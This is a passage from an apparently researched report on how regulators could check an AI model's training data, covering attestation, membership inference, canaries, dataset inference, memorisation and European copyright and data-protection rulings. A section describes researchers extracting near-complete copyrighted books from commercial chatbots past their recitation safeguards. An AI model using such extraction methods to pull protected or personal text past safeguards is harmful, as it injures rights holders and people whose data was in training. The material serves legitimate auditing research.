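Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the computer can't read or alter. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware measures the software it loads at launch and signs the result, a process called attestation, and anyone can trace the signature to the manufacturer.

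The signature shows which program the chip loaded, but not which data the program read. To cover the data, the program would have to hash every batch and include the hashes in a signed record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that a developer could use attestation to show that it had not trained on a prohibited data set, without revealing the data to the regulator.

The same paper describes attestation as unsuitable for frontier training because secure AI chips could not yet work together. That already looks out of date. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published a few months later, describes systems that encrypt the links between several chips, although it deals with running finished models, not training them. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, and an undeclared chip could add data missing from the signed record.

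Secure areas on ordinary processors are more widespread but far too slow for training. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, found that fine-tuning a fairly small image model took 211 seconds inside one and 7 seconds on normal hardware. They therefore train on normal hardware, log hashes along the way and later repeat blocks of the work in the secure area, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights, took 11% to 28% longer with the logging.

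The customer chooses which blocks to check at random after the developer has handed over the hashes. If the developer tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random would reveal it about 65% of the time. If the developer tampered with only one, the chance would be 1%. A customer who suspects hidden data can instead check the block where the text enters the model at every step, since these checks cover only a small fraction of all the blocks. But Jin and colleagues assume that the customer supplied the training data and knows what should be there. A regulator would first have to get the data, or its hashes, from the developer.

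Storage is another obstacle. The logs for Qwen3-14B took up at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a million examples would take up about 87 terabytes, and pre-training uses billions of passages.

Attestation also requires trusting the manufacturer and the chip's physical security. Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, though doing so usually leaves damage that an inspector could find.

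### Records have to exist

The fine-tuning methods start from a finished base model and don't cover how its developer made it. They could show that nobody added the leaflet during fine-tuning, but it may already have been in the pre-training data.

Even a perfect proof of pre-training would show only which data the developer used, not what the model learned from it. The overfitting that Choi and colleagues measured peaks just after the model trains on a document and then declines. A transcript could show that the leaflet was in a particular batch, but the model might have lost the wrong dose by the end of training, thousands of steps later.

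All these methods also need records from the training run itself. A developer can't make an old model's seed depend on its data after training. If the developer kept the checkpoints and the order of the data, a verifier can still retrain segments, and the Olmo 3 team has published much of what that would require. But a false transcript is easier to construct without a seed that depends on the data. A regulator that wants this kind of evidence has to require the records before training begins. If the developer kept no such records, the regulator can only test the finished weights.

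## Testing from the model whether a text was in its training data

An inspector without access to the corpus or the training records can still run texts through the finished model. The model tends to predict texts from the corpus better than similar new ones, and membership inference uses this difference to test whether a given text was in the corpus.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced the method for simpler models that sort records into categories. They built their targets with Google's and Amazon's cloud services, which return predictions but hide how the model works. They therefore trained imitations, called shadow models, on data they chose. Since they knew which records each shadow model had trained on, they could train another program to distinguish its outputs on those records from its outputs on others.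 For models trained on 10,000 retail records, that program had a median accuracy of 94% with Google's service and 74% with Amazon's. It was also over 70% accurate on hospital records, which threatens privacy. If a model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns that person's diagnosis.

The simplest test takes the model's average penalty per token on a text and flags the text if this falls below a threshold. But a drug leaflet is full of stock phrases such as "keep out of the reach of children", and a model may predict these well without having trained on that leaflet. To adjust for this, researchers can subtract the penalty that a second model gives the same text, or divide the penalty by the text's compressed size, because predictable text compresses well. Another method, Min-K%, averages over only the least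 probable tokens, which might include an unusual dose.

All of these scores require the model's token probabilities, which public chatbots usually don't show. The Commission could compute them from the weights, which it can demand in an evaluation under the EU AI Act. A developer could also use Liang and colleagues' zero-knowledge method to prove the penalty without revealing the weights.

### Two error rates

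The true positive rate is the share of texts in the corpus that a test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of texts outside the corpus that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

Suppose an inspector has 1,000 leaflets, of which 50 were in the corpus, and a test with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. The test flags 5 of the 50, and 9 or 10 of the other 950, so about two-thirds of the flagged leaflets were not in the corpus. If 500 of the 1,000 had been in the corpus, the same test would have flagged 50 correctly and 5 wrongly. To interpret a flag, the inspector has to estimate how many of the leaflets were in the corpus, which is close to what the inspector was using the test to find out.

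Researchers often summarize a test's performance with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random text from the corpus scores higher than a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC covers all possible thresholds, a test with a decent AUC may still detect very few of the texts that were in the corpus at the low false positive rate that an accusation requires.

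### Why early tests seemed to work

Several early tests on language models reported AUCs of around 0.8. To calculate an AUC, researchers needed texts that were in the training corpus and texts that weren't, but developers rarely disclosed either, so researchers often used dates to sort the texts. One popular test set, WikiMIA, took Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as training texts and pages from after the start of 2023 as texts outside the corpus.

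Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that these groups can be told apart without a model. They wrote a program that looked for dates in each text and labelled it a training text if it mentioned none after 2022. At a false positive rate of 5%, the program identified 52.3% of the training texts, while the best published test, which did use a model, identified 43.2%. A classifier that looked only at which words occurred identified 94.7%. Methods like these, which don't use a model, beat the best published result on all eight test sets they examined, though sometimes only narrowly. Narrowing the gap in dates between the groups didn't fully solve the problem, because scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain certain terms, including "GPT-4", which OpenAI released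 in March.

A blind method's success doesn't prove that the model-based tests relied on the same clues. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that they did. It compared two sets of Wikipedia passages, one that the developer of the Pythia models had held out of training and one from after 2023. Pythia had trained on neither, but Min-K% still separated them with an AUC of 0.7, as if the older passages were training data.

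*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) reports five tests on models with up to 12 billion weights. For a fair comparison, the tests used Pythia's published training texts and texts held out from the same sources. No AUC exceeded 0.6 except on program code. Replacing the held-out Wikipedia passages with articles from August 2023 or later raised the best AUC for the largest model from 0.58 to 0.80.

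Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results. Large models usually train on each text about once, among billions of others, so a single text has little effect on the model. The texts that counted as new also overlapped with the training data. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia passages also occurred in the training data.

An inspector also needs a copy of the text almost identical to the one the developer used. Duan and colleagues replaced one token in each training text with a random one. They set a test's threshold so that the test flagged 10% of ordinary texts from outside the training data, and it flagged less than 1% of the altered training texts. A scanning error in the inspector's copy of the leaflet could therefore hide a real match.

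The inspector could instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to "50" and "5" in the leaflet's sentence about the dose. If "50" were far more probable, that would be evidence that the model contains the wrong dose, but much weaker evidence that it was trained on the leaflet.

### A stronger test with thousands of models

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) checked whether a stronger test would work better. They used LiRA, one of the strongest known methods, and trained more than 4,000 models, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on parts of the C4 web corpus.

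LiRA estimates what the penalty on a text should be with and without training on it. In most experiments the team trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts, so that about half of the models trained on any given text. For each text, they fitted one bell curve to the penalties from the models that had trained on it and another to the penalties from those that hadn't. They then computed the penalty from the model under test and compared how well it fitted the two curves:

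score = likelihood of this penalty after training on the text ÷ likelihood of this penalty without it

A score above 1 favours the view that the text was in the training data.

When the models trained once on a typical amount of data for their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, with 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. Repetition made texts easier to detect. In one experiment, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. Texts from late in training also tended to be easier to detect, as Choi and colleagues' overfitting results would suggest.

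Even among the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training texts, only 713 were. Choosing at random would have given about 500. The team also could not get the model to reproduce any of the 713 in a realistic number of attempts, so correctly identifying a training text doesn't show that a model can reproduce it.

Hayes and colleagues see these results as an upper limit on what tests that use less compute could achieve in the same setting. The results don't show what would happen with a frontier model, and no regulator could afford to find out by training 128 versions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the team kept the amount of data fixed, larger models were easier to test, but developers usually train larger models on more data.

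### Whether anyone can measure the false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that a better test would not solve the problem. To accuse a developer of training on the leaflet, an inspector has to show that the model's behaviour would be unlikely if it had not trained on it. The relevant false positive rate is

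the probability that the test flags the leaflet, given a model trained the same way but without the leaflet

To measure this, somebody would have to train such models. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the corpus or the training procedure, and training even one more large model costs too much.

Researchers usually estimate the false positive rate from other texts that the model can't have trained on, such as leaflets published after it came out. This measures how often one model gives a low penalty to texts it hasn't seen, but the inspector needs to know how often models trained without the faulty leaflet would give that leaflet a low penalty. Suppose half of those models would do so by chance, and every model gives all the comparison leaflets a high penalty. The estimated false positive rate would be zero, but the true rate for the faulty leaflet would be 50%. Newer leaflets may also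 differ in style or mention newer drugs, a problem similar to the one in WikiMIA.

Choosing texts from just before and just after the end of data collection reduces those differences. However, this works only for texts from those few weeks, and the developer's announced date may be wrong. The developer may also have collected some sources much earlier, in which case the corpus contains none of the tested texts from those sources, even if it contains older ones.

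Another approach compares a published text with unpublished drafts. The final version is usually more polished, which can lower its penalty whether or not the model trained on it. Once a text is published, other people also write about it and quote it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that included "Leo Osborne". A model that trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still give the version with "Harry Potter" a lower penalty. Similarly, if newspapers had quoted the faulty leaflet when the drug maker withdrew it, a model could predict its wording without having trained on the leaflet.

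The argument is a convincing reason not to treat a flag as proof that a particular text was in the training data. But the tests can still be useful to a regulator, which may only need a reason to demand a search of the corpus. A regulator can also ask for texts that the developer held out of training at random, which would make a much better comparison group than newer texts. It would then have to trust the developer's word that these texts were held out, or check the training records.

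### Canaries and copyright traps

Zhang and colleagues accept some kinds of evidence as proof that a text was in the training data. One is the extraction of long passages word for word, which a model is unlikely to produce by chance. Another is a canary, a unique random string that someone adds to a text before publishing it.

Suppose the drug maker draws one string at random from a million possible strings and hides it in the code of its web page, where a crawler will pick it up but a patient won't see it. Later, an inspector computes the model's penalty on all million strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the chosen string, nothing sets it apart from the unused ones, and every rank is equally likely. The inspector decides beforehand to report a match only if the string is among the k lowest. With N possible strings,

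false positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

If the chosen string is among the lowest 10,000 of the million, the inspector can report a match with a false positive rate of at most 1%. This calculation requires no knowledge of the corpus and no retraining, but the string must have been drawn at random, and the choice must not have affected anything else the developer trained on. Because the string means nothing, other writers have no reason to repeat it.

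The formula limits false accusations but doesn't give the rate at which the test will detect a canary that was in the corpus. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tested detection in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), using invented sentences similar to canaries, which they call traps. They inserted the traps into public-domain books and worked with the developers of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights, to include the books in its 3 trillion training tokens. The model trained on each book twice. Traps that appeared 100 times in a book were undetectable. With 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap, the AUC was about 0.75, rising to about 0.8 for the least predictable wording.

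Those 1,000 copies add up to 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average book in the experiment. Adding them to a 3,000-token leaflet would make it more than 30 times as long. A publisher could spread copies of one trap over thousands of pages, but the developer's software may remove repeated text. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes varying the copies slightly so that this software is less likely to remove them. The paper acknowledges that quality filters might still affect the traps and that a developer who knows about them could remove them on purpose.

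Canaries also can't help with the withdrawn leaflet, because nobody planted one in it. They are more useful when the developer cooperates. According to *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), privacy auditors routinely insert canaries into fine-tuning data and test whether the model reveals them. The paper also describes a test for text written by the fine-tuned model. Auditors train a second model on that text and check whether the second model gives the planted canaries higher probabilities than similar unused ones. This could help a regulator find traces of a teacher model's data in synthetic text that a word search would miss.

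A watermark spreads the random signal through the whole text. The publisher uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and slightly favours the green ones when it generates or rewords the text. A model trained on the result may also use more green words than chance would explain. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this when only 5% of the training text had a watermark. Again, the publisher must act before the developer collects the data.

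### Testing many texts together

A signal too weak to identify one text can become clear over many. If training on a text shifts its score by a tenth of a standard deviation, a test on single texts would have an AUC of only about 0.53. But with 1,000 suspect texts and 1,000 comparison texts, the gap between their average scores would be more than twice its standard error. A gap that large would happen by chance in just over 1% of cases.

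Dataset inference uses this effect to test whether a developer trained on a collection. Maini and colleagues start with published texts that an author suspects the developer used and unpublished texts of the same kind. They compute many membership scores for half of each group and fit a simple model to find which scores separate the groups. They then apply that model to the remaining texts and test whether its average output differs between the groups.

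For Pythia, the method distinguished the training texts from held-out texts in every part of the corpus, with p-values below 0.1. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one measured if the developer had trained on neither group. When the team compared two groups of held-out texts, the p-value was always above 0.5. These results are encouraging, but a regulator using a threshold of 0.1 could still wrongly accuse one in ten developers who had not used the texts. That error rate is too high to justify a fine on this evidence alone.

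The method needs about 1,000 passages. Maini and colleagues expect a trusted arbiter, such as a law enforcement agency, to obtain the penalties from the developer. They suggest using an author's drafts as the comparison group, an approach Zhang and colleagues criticize with the Harry Potter example. A medicines regulator could avoid part of that problem by writing two equally good versions of each new official leaflet and publishing one at random. If few other websites copied the published versions, the model's preference for their wording would work much like a canary.

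Later versions need less access. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) needs only the model's answers, but it doesn't work if the developer trained on fewer than half of the suspect texts. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model on some of the suspect texts and measures how much its output changes on the rest. The change is larger if the original training data included the suspect texts. The inspector doesn't need token probabilities but must be able to fine-tune the model.

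These versions could help establish whether a developer had trained on a drug maker's whole archive, but none is designed to test a single leaflet.

### An auditing framework from 2026

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) combines tests of single documents with tests of whole collections, and adds a way to list the suspicious documents in a collection.

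Their method first splits each document into passages and computes several membership scores for each. It combines the scores using weights learned from documents whose status the auditor already knows. It then compares each passage with passages from outside the corpus, which gives a p-value for the passage, and averages the following quantity over the document:

cot(π × p-value)

A p-value of 0.5 contributes nothing, while a p-value of 0.001 contributes about 318. One passage with a very low p-value can therefore outweigh many uninformative ones, so this method would suit a leaflet that shares most of its wording with other leaflets.

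The auditor then compares the document's score with the scores of other documents that the developer didn't use:

document p-value = (1 + number of comparison documents that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of comparison documents)

With 99 comparison documents, the lowest possible value is 0.01. To test a collection, the auditor checks whether its scores are distributed differently from those of the comparison documents. To list suspicious documents, the auditor uses a standard correction for multiple tests, which keeps the expected share of false positives on the list below a chosen limit, here 10%.

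Niu and colleagues tested all three steps on data whose status they knew:

| Documents | How the model trained on them | Caught at a 1% false positive rate | Share of training documents listed when half the collection was used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific papers | Pre-training | 15.6% | Under 10% |
| Synthetic web text | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 15.2% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, two passes | 53.5% | About 75% |

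For the scientific papers, the simple penalty test had an AUC of only 0.53, in line with Duan and colleagues' results, while the new method reached 0.76. When a developer had trained on half the papers in a collection, the collection test detected this about 75% of the time with 30 papers and almost always with 100. But the list identified fewer than a tenth of the papers used. So a regulator could have good evidence that a developer had used a publisher's archive without being able to name most of the articles.

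Suppose the method performed as well on the leaflet as on the scientific papers, and the inspector initially thought there was a 50% chance that the leaflet was in the corpus. A flag would raise that probability to 94%, but the absence of a flag would lower it only to 46%. The test is therefore almost useless for clearing a developer, and the 94% figure holds only if the false positive rate is really 1%.

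The guarantee on that rate assumes exchangeability, which means that if the developer hadn't trained on the leaflet, the leaflet's score would behave like a random draw from the comparison documents' scores. This partly answers the objection that one model may treat one text oddly, because the error rate then already includes such cases. But an inspector picks the leaflet because it is unusual, and its wrong dose and the news coverage of its withdrawal could both affect its score. Niu and colleagues show that a small departure from exchangeability can raise the false positive rate only by a limited amount. If the departure changes the probability of any outcome by at most two percentage points, a false positive rate of 1% becomes at most 3%. For a closed model, however, the inspector has no good way to measure the departure.

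A poorly chosen comparison group can easily cause errors. In an experiment with medical records, researchers filled the comparison group with records that had long answers. In collections where the developer had used one record in ten, more than 10% of the records listed as training data had not been used.

The method also needs examples of documents that were and were not in the corpus. Niu and colleagues suggest getting these from the developer. If the developer does not help, they propose using older public texts as likely training documents and texts published after the model's release as outside documents, which could bring back the problem with dates. One of their own experiments, on the BookTection test set, compares books published by 2021 with books from 2023. Das and colleagues had already warned that BookTection probably had the same flaw as the test set it extended.

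## Recovering training text from a model, and whether the model contains it

If a model writes out a long, distinctive passage that was not in its prompt, that is evidence that the model trained on the passage and that its weights still hold it. Researchers call recovering such text "extraction" and the storage that makes it possible "memorisation". Courts now also rely on extraction when deciding whether a model is a copy of the works it trained on.

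### Why one query can find nothing

In the usual test, researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Most use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, and prompt the model only once per passage.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, fails to recover training text. The largest Pythia model's output matched the training text for 36 tokens. The correct next token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding picked a different one and the rest of the output was different. Repeating the query wouldn't have helped, because greedy decoding gives the same output every time. But chatbots usually pick tokens at random, weighted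 by probability. With a common setting of that kind, the model would have produced the exact text in 16.2% of attempts.

Hayes and colleagues therefore calculate the probability p that the model continues the passage word for word:

p = p(token 51 | tokens 1 to 50) × p(token 52 | tokens 1 to 51) × … × p(token 100 | tokens 1 to 99)

The inspector doesn't have to generate any text for this. Running the whole passage through the model once gives the probability of each correct token, and the inspector multiplies them. The rest is the same arithmetic as for random draws from a corpus:

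chance of at least one exact copy in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

To check the formula, the team generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched it. Here is what it gives for several values of p:

| p | Chance of a copy in 10 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 16.2% | 83% | 17 |
| 1% | 10% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 3,000 |

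A p of 1% is extremely high for 50 tokens in a row, because the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 91% on average. It almost never predicts unfamiliar prose that well, so a model with a p of 1% very probably contains the passage. However, an inspector who prompts the model only once has a 99% chance of not seeing it.

### Books in models with public weights

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues calculated p throughout 200 books for 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. The team picked half of the 200 at random. The other half included famous books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

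They started a new 100-token passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, then calculated the share of the book's characters that fell within at least one memorised continuation.

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, memorised the most, but still only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. However, it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and 96.3% of the first Harry Potter book. The next table uses stricter thresholds and compares the Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta.

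| Model | Book | Share with p of at least 1% | Share with p of at least 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% |

All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels. An inspector with a perfect search of the training data would have found Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim* in each corpus, but still would not have known which model could reproduce which book.

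Popularity explains part of the variation, because websites copy and quote famous books. The passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that the seven largest models had all memorised contain quotations that appear widely online. Larger models also tend to memorise more, but models of about the same size can differ widely. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while a DeepSeek model had memorised 3.9% and an Alibaba model 5.8%. Cooper and colleagues attribute such gaps to training choices, though neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has disclosed whether it used Books3.

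The team also tried to recover a whole book. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and repeatedly had it continue its own output. It produced nearly the entire Harry Potter novel, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They call this an extreme case.

To check whether a model could produce such matches by chance, the team tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage reached the 0.1% threshold. For one of these novels, none of about 62,000 passages had a p above one in a quadrillion.

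Microsoft's Phi-4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, but it could reproduce four short stretches of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These were famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Extraction therefore shows that a model trained on certain words, but not which document they came from. An inspector should test the leaflet's clumsy sentence rather than its stock phrases, which the model could have learned elsewhere.

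### What exact matching misses

A model can contain a text even when p is low, because a longer opening can bring out more of it. Cooper and colleagues recovered about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with openings of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% with openings of 800 tokens. An inspector who has the whole leaflet should therefore try long openings as well as short ones.

Exact matching also misses near-copies, such as one with a changed comma. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of continuations that differ from the original by only a few tokens. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an older Llama model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text, and a 35.8% chance of producing either the exact text or one of two slightly different versions.

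A passage has too many possible near-copies to check them all, and estimating their total probability from random outputs can take around 100,000 attempts per passage. The team's method builds continuations token by token, keeping only the 20 or so most probable at each step. This gives a minimum for the true total probability and takes about as much computation as 20 attempts. For an OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights, the method raised the share of Wikipedia passages that count as memorised from 1.42% to 2.57%.

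Like near-matching in a corpus search, this method can't distinguish the faulty leaflet from the corrected one, so the inspector has to check the dose separately.

### Books in commercial models

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting protected text, and they usually don't reveal the probabilities needed to calculate p. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, nevertheless recovered book text from all four commercial models they tested in August and September 2025. They counted only long stretches that matched the book nearly word for word. These are their best results for the first Harry Potter book:

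| Model | Developer | Share of the book recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% |

The table doesn't rank the models by how much of the book they contain, because each figure comes from a single run and the settings differed between models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% measures only what it reproduced, and it may contain much more of the book.

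Harry Potter is again unusual in how much of it can be recovered. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, and most experiments recovered 10% or less of the text. They recovered nearly the full text of two of these books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results may not hold for models released since then.

A regulator with the weights could avoid most of these difficulties by calculating p without a filter in the way. This would take little computation. The more than 3,000 experiments on open models took the equivalent of 394 days on one AI chip, or about three hours each, and a leaflet should take less time because it is much shorter than a book.

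### How much a model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated how much a model can memorize by training models on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. The improvement in its predictions, in bits, measures how much it has stored. As the team increased the amount of data, this figure rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Their models had between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights.

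If the same rate held for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its 1.6 trillion weights could store about 5.8 trillion bits, or 720 gigabytes. It trained on 33 trillion tokens, so that is less than a fifth of a bit per token. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 takes about 17 bits. At 17 bits each, the model could store at most around 340 billion tokens, or 1% of its corpus.

That limit may be too low for ordinary prose, because the model can already predict much of it from general patterns and needs to store only the rest. If the rest came to 3 bits per token, the limit would be nearly 6%. But a model that reached this limit would have no capacity left for anything else. Morris and colleagues also found that once a model's capacity is full, more data makes it memorise less and rely more on general patterns.

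The estimate depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight from a similar test with random data. Its smallest model seems to have had around 5,000 weights, so it is even further in size from a commercial model than the models Morris and colleagues used. At 0.8 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro could hold about 0.2% of its corpus if each token takes 17 bits to store.

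All these figures are strong evidence against the idea that a model is a compressed copy of everything it trained on, but they are almost useless for clearing a developer whose model is suspected of containing a particular document. At 17 bits per token, a leaflet of 3,000 tokens would take up about one part in 110 million of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's capacity, so the model has plenty of room for it.

### Whether the weights are a copy

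Cooper and colleagues endorse the view that text a model can output must be encoded in its weights, since "there is nowhere else it could be". Hayes and colleagues, whose team also included Cooper, state that models do not "contain" bitwise copies of their training data. Both statements can be right, because a model can produce a novel from a short prompt even though no string of bits in its weights matches the text. Whether that makes the model a copy is a legal question, and courts in Munich and London answered it differently within a week of each other in November 2025.

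The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine popular German songs. GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists, argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had stored the lyrics, because ChatGPT reproduced them almost exactly when users asked. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. OpenAI replied that its models hold statistical patterns and no particular texts. OpenAI also argued, according to Intellepedia's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability*, that a model produces only probabilities, and that the text a user sees also depends on the prompt and on random choices between tokens.

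The court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains that the judges found the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by coincidence. In their view, storing a work as numerical probabilities still copies it. GEMA didn't have to locate the lyrics in the weights, because simple requests, such as for a song's chorus, produced them.

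OpenAI also relied on an EU exception that allows copying for text and data mining. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the judges decided that the exception covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies inside a model. They held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs.

OpenAI's argument about randomness is weak when a model is likely to reproduce the text. If a model has a 90% chance of completing a verse correctly, random choices spoil only one attempt in ten. The argument about prompts would be stronger if users had typed in most of the lyrics, but a song's title contains very little of the information in its verses. OpenAI has appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that models do not store copies that anyone can simply call up, so the ruling misunderstands the technology.

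The Munich court took the same approach on 31 July 2026, when GEMA won a case against the music generator Suno. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* reports that, under the court's test, a hidden copy is still a copy if a simple, open-ended prompt can retrieve the entire work. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still store a picture or a song. Suno has said it will appeal.

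That comparison fits *1984* in Llama 3.1 70B quite well, but it fits *Sandman Slim* in the same model poorly. A JPEG file reproduces the picture saved in it, whereas a model can reproduce only some of its training texts, and nobody can tell which ones without testing. A claimant therefore needs evidence about the particular work.

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for training the image generator Stable Diffusion on its photographs, but had dropped most of its copyright case by the end of the trial. It dropped its claim about training because the evidence suggested that the training took place on servers outside the United Kingdom, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. It also dropped its claim about the model's outputs, saying that Stability had agreed to block the prompts in question.

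Getty still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy", which Stability could not lawfully import. Getty called the weights a transformed version of its photographs, and Stability answered that nobody could reconstruct the photographs from them, according to Intellepedia's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion*. The High Court sided with Stability on 4 November. An infringing copy must have contained or stored the work at some point, and the court found that this model never had, as Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* reports.

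The two courts applied different laws and had different evidence. In Munich, the model reproduced the lyrics on request, whereas in London, Getty was no longer pursuing any claim about outputs. An English court would find it much harder to say that Llama 3.1 70B had never stored Harry Potter, because nearly all of the book can be extracted from the model.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing the following year. The outcome could matter most for developers who publish their weights. Cooper and colleagues point out that if a model is an infringing copy, every download may be another infringement, and that courts can order infringing copies destroyed.

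The EU's Court of Justice also has a case on generative AI, brought by a Hungarian publisher against Google. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered his non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) reports that he considers the questions about training hypothetical, partly because nothing shows that Google trained its model on the publisher's articles. He added that the exception for text and data mining should in principle cover training if the developer had lawful access and the rights holder had not opted out. The opinion doesn't settle the Munich dispute, which also concerns the copies that remain after training.

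### Whether the weights contain personal data

People in the EU have the right to see the data an organisation holds about them and, in many cases, to have it corrected or erased. If a model's weights contain personal data, those rights could apply to the model itself, and a developer can't easily delete one person's data from the weights.

The Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper in July 2024 that language models contain no personal data. Training cuts text into tokens, often fragments of words, and the weights record only relationships between them. On this view, an output that names a real person doesn't prove that the model stores personal data, because a model can produce a true statement by chance. The authority also considered that extracting personal data could take disproportionate effort, which matters because the legal test depends on the means somebody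 is reasonably likely to use. People would still have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and training would have to be lawful.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024 that December, rejecting the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from it, and very unlikely that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Authorities have to assess this for each model, and the Board lists resistance to extraction among what they can test.

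The Board's position fits the evidence better. Hamburg's argument about tokens would also imply that Llama 3.1 70B doesn't contain Harry Potter, since Meta cut that book into tokens too. The argument about effort is more serious, but its strength depends on the model and on p. Suppose a prompt produces somebody's phone number with a p of 0.1%. One curious person might give up before seeing it, but in a million uses of that prompt the number would appear about a thousand times. Hayes and colleagues also note that somebody who wants a phone or credit card number can often check the model's answers elsewhere to find the right one.

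The Board's opinion guides national authorities, but courts can still disagree with it.

### Holding a text and knowing its facts

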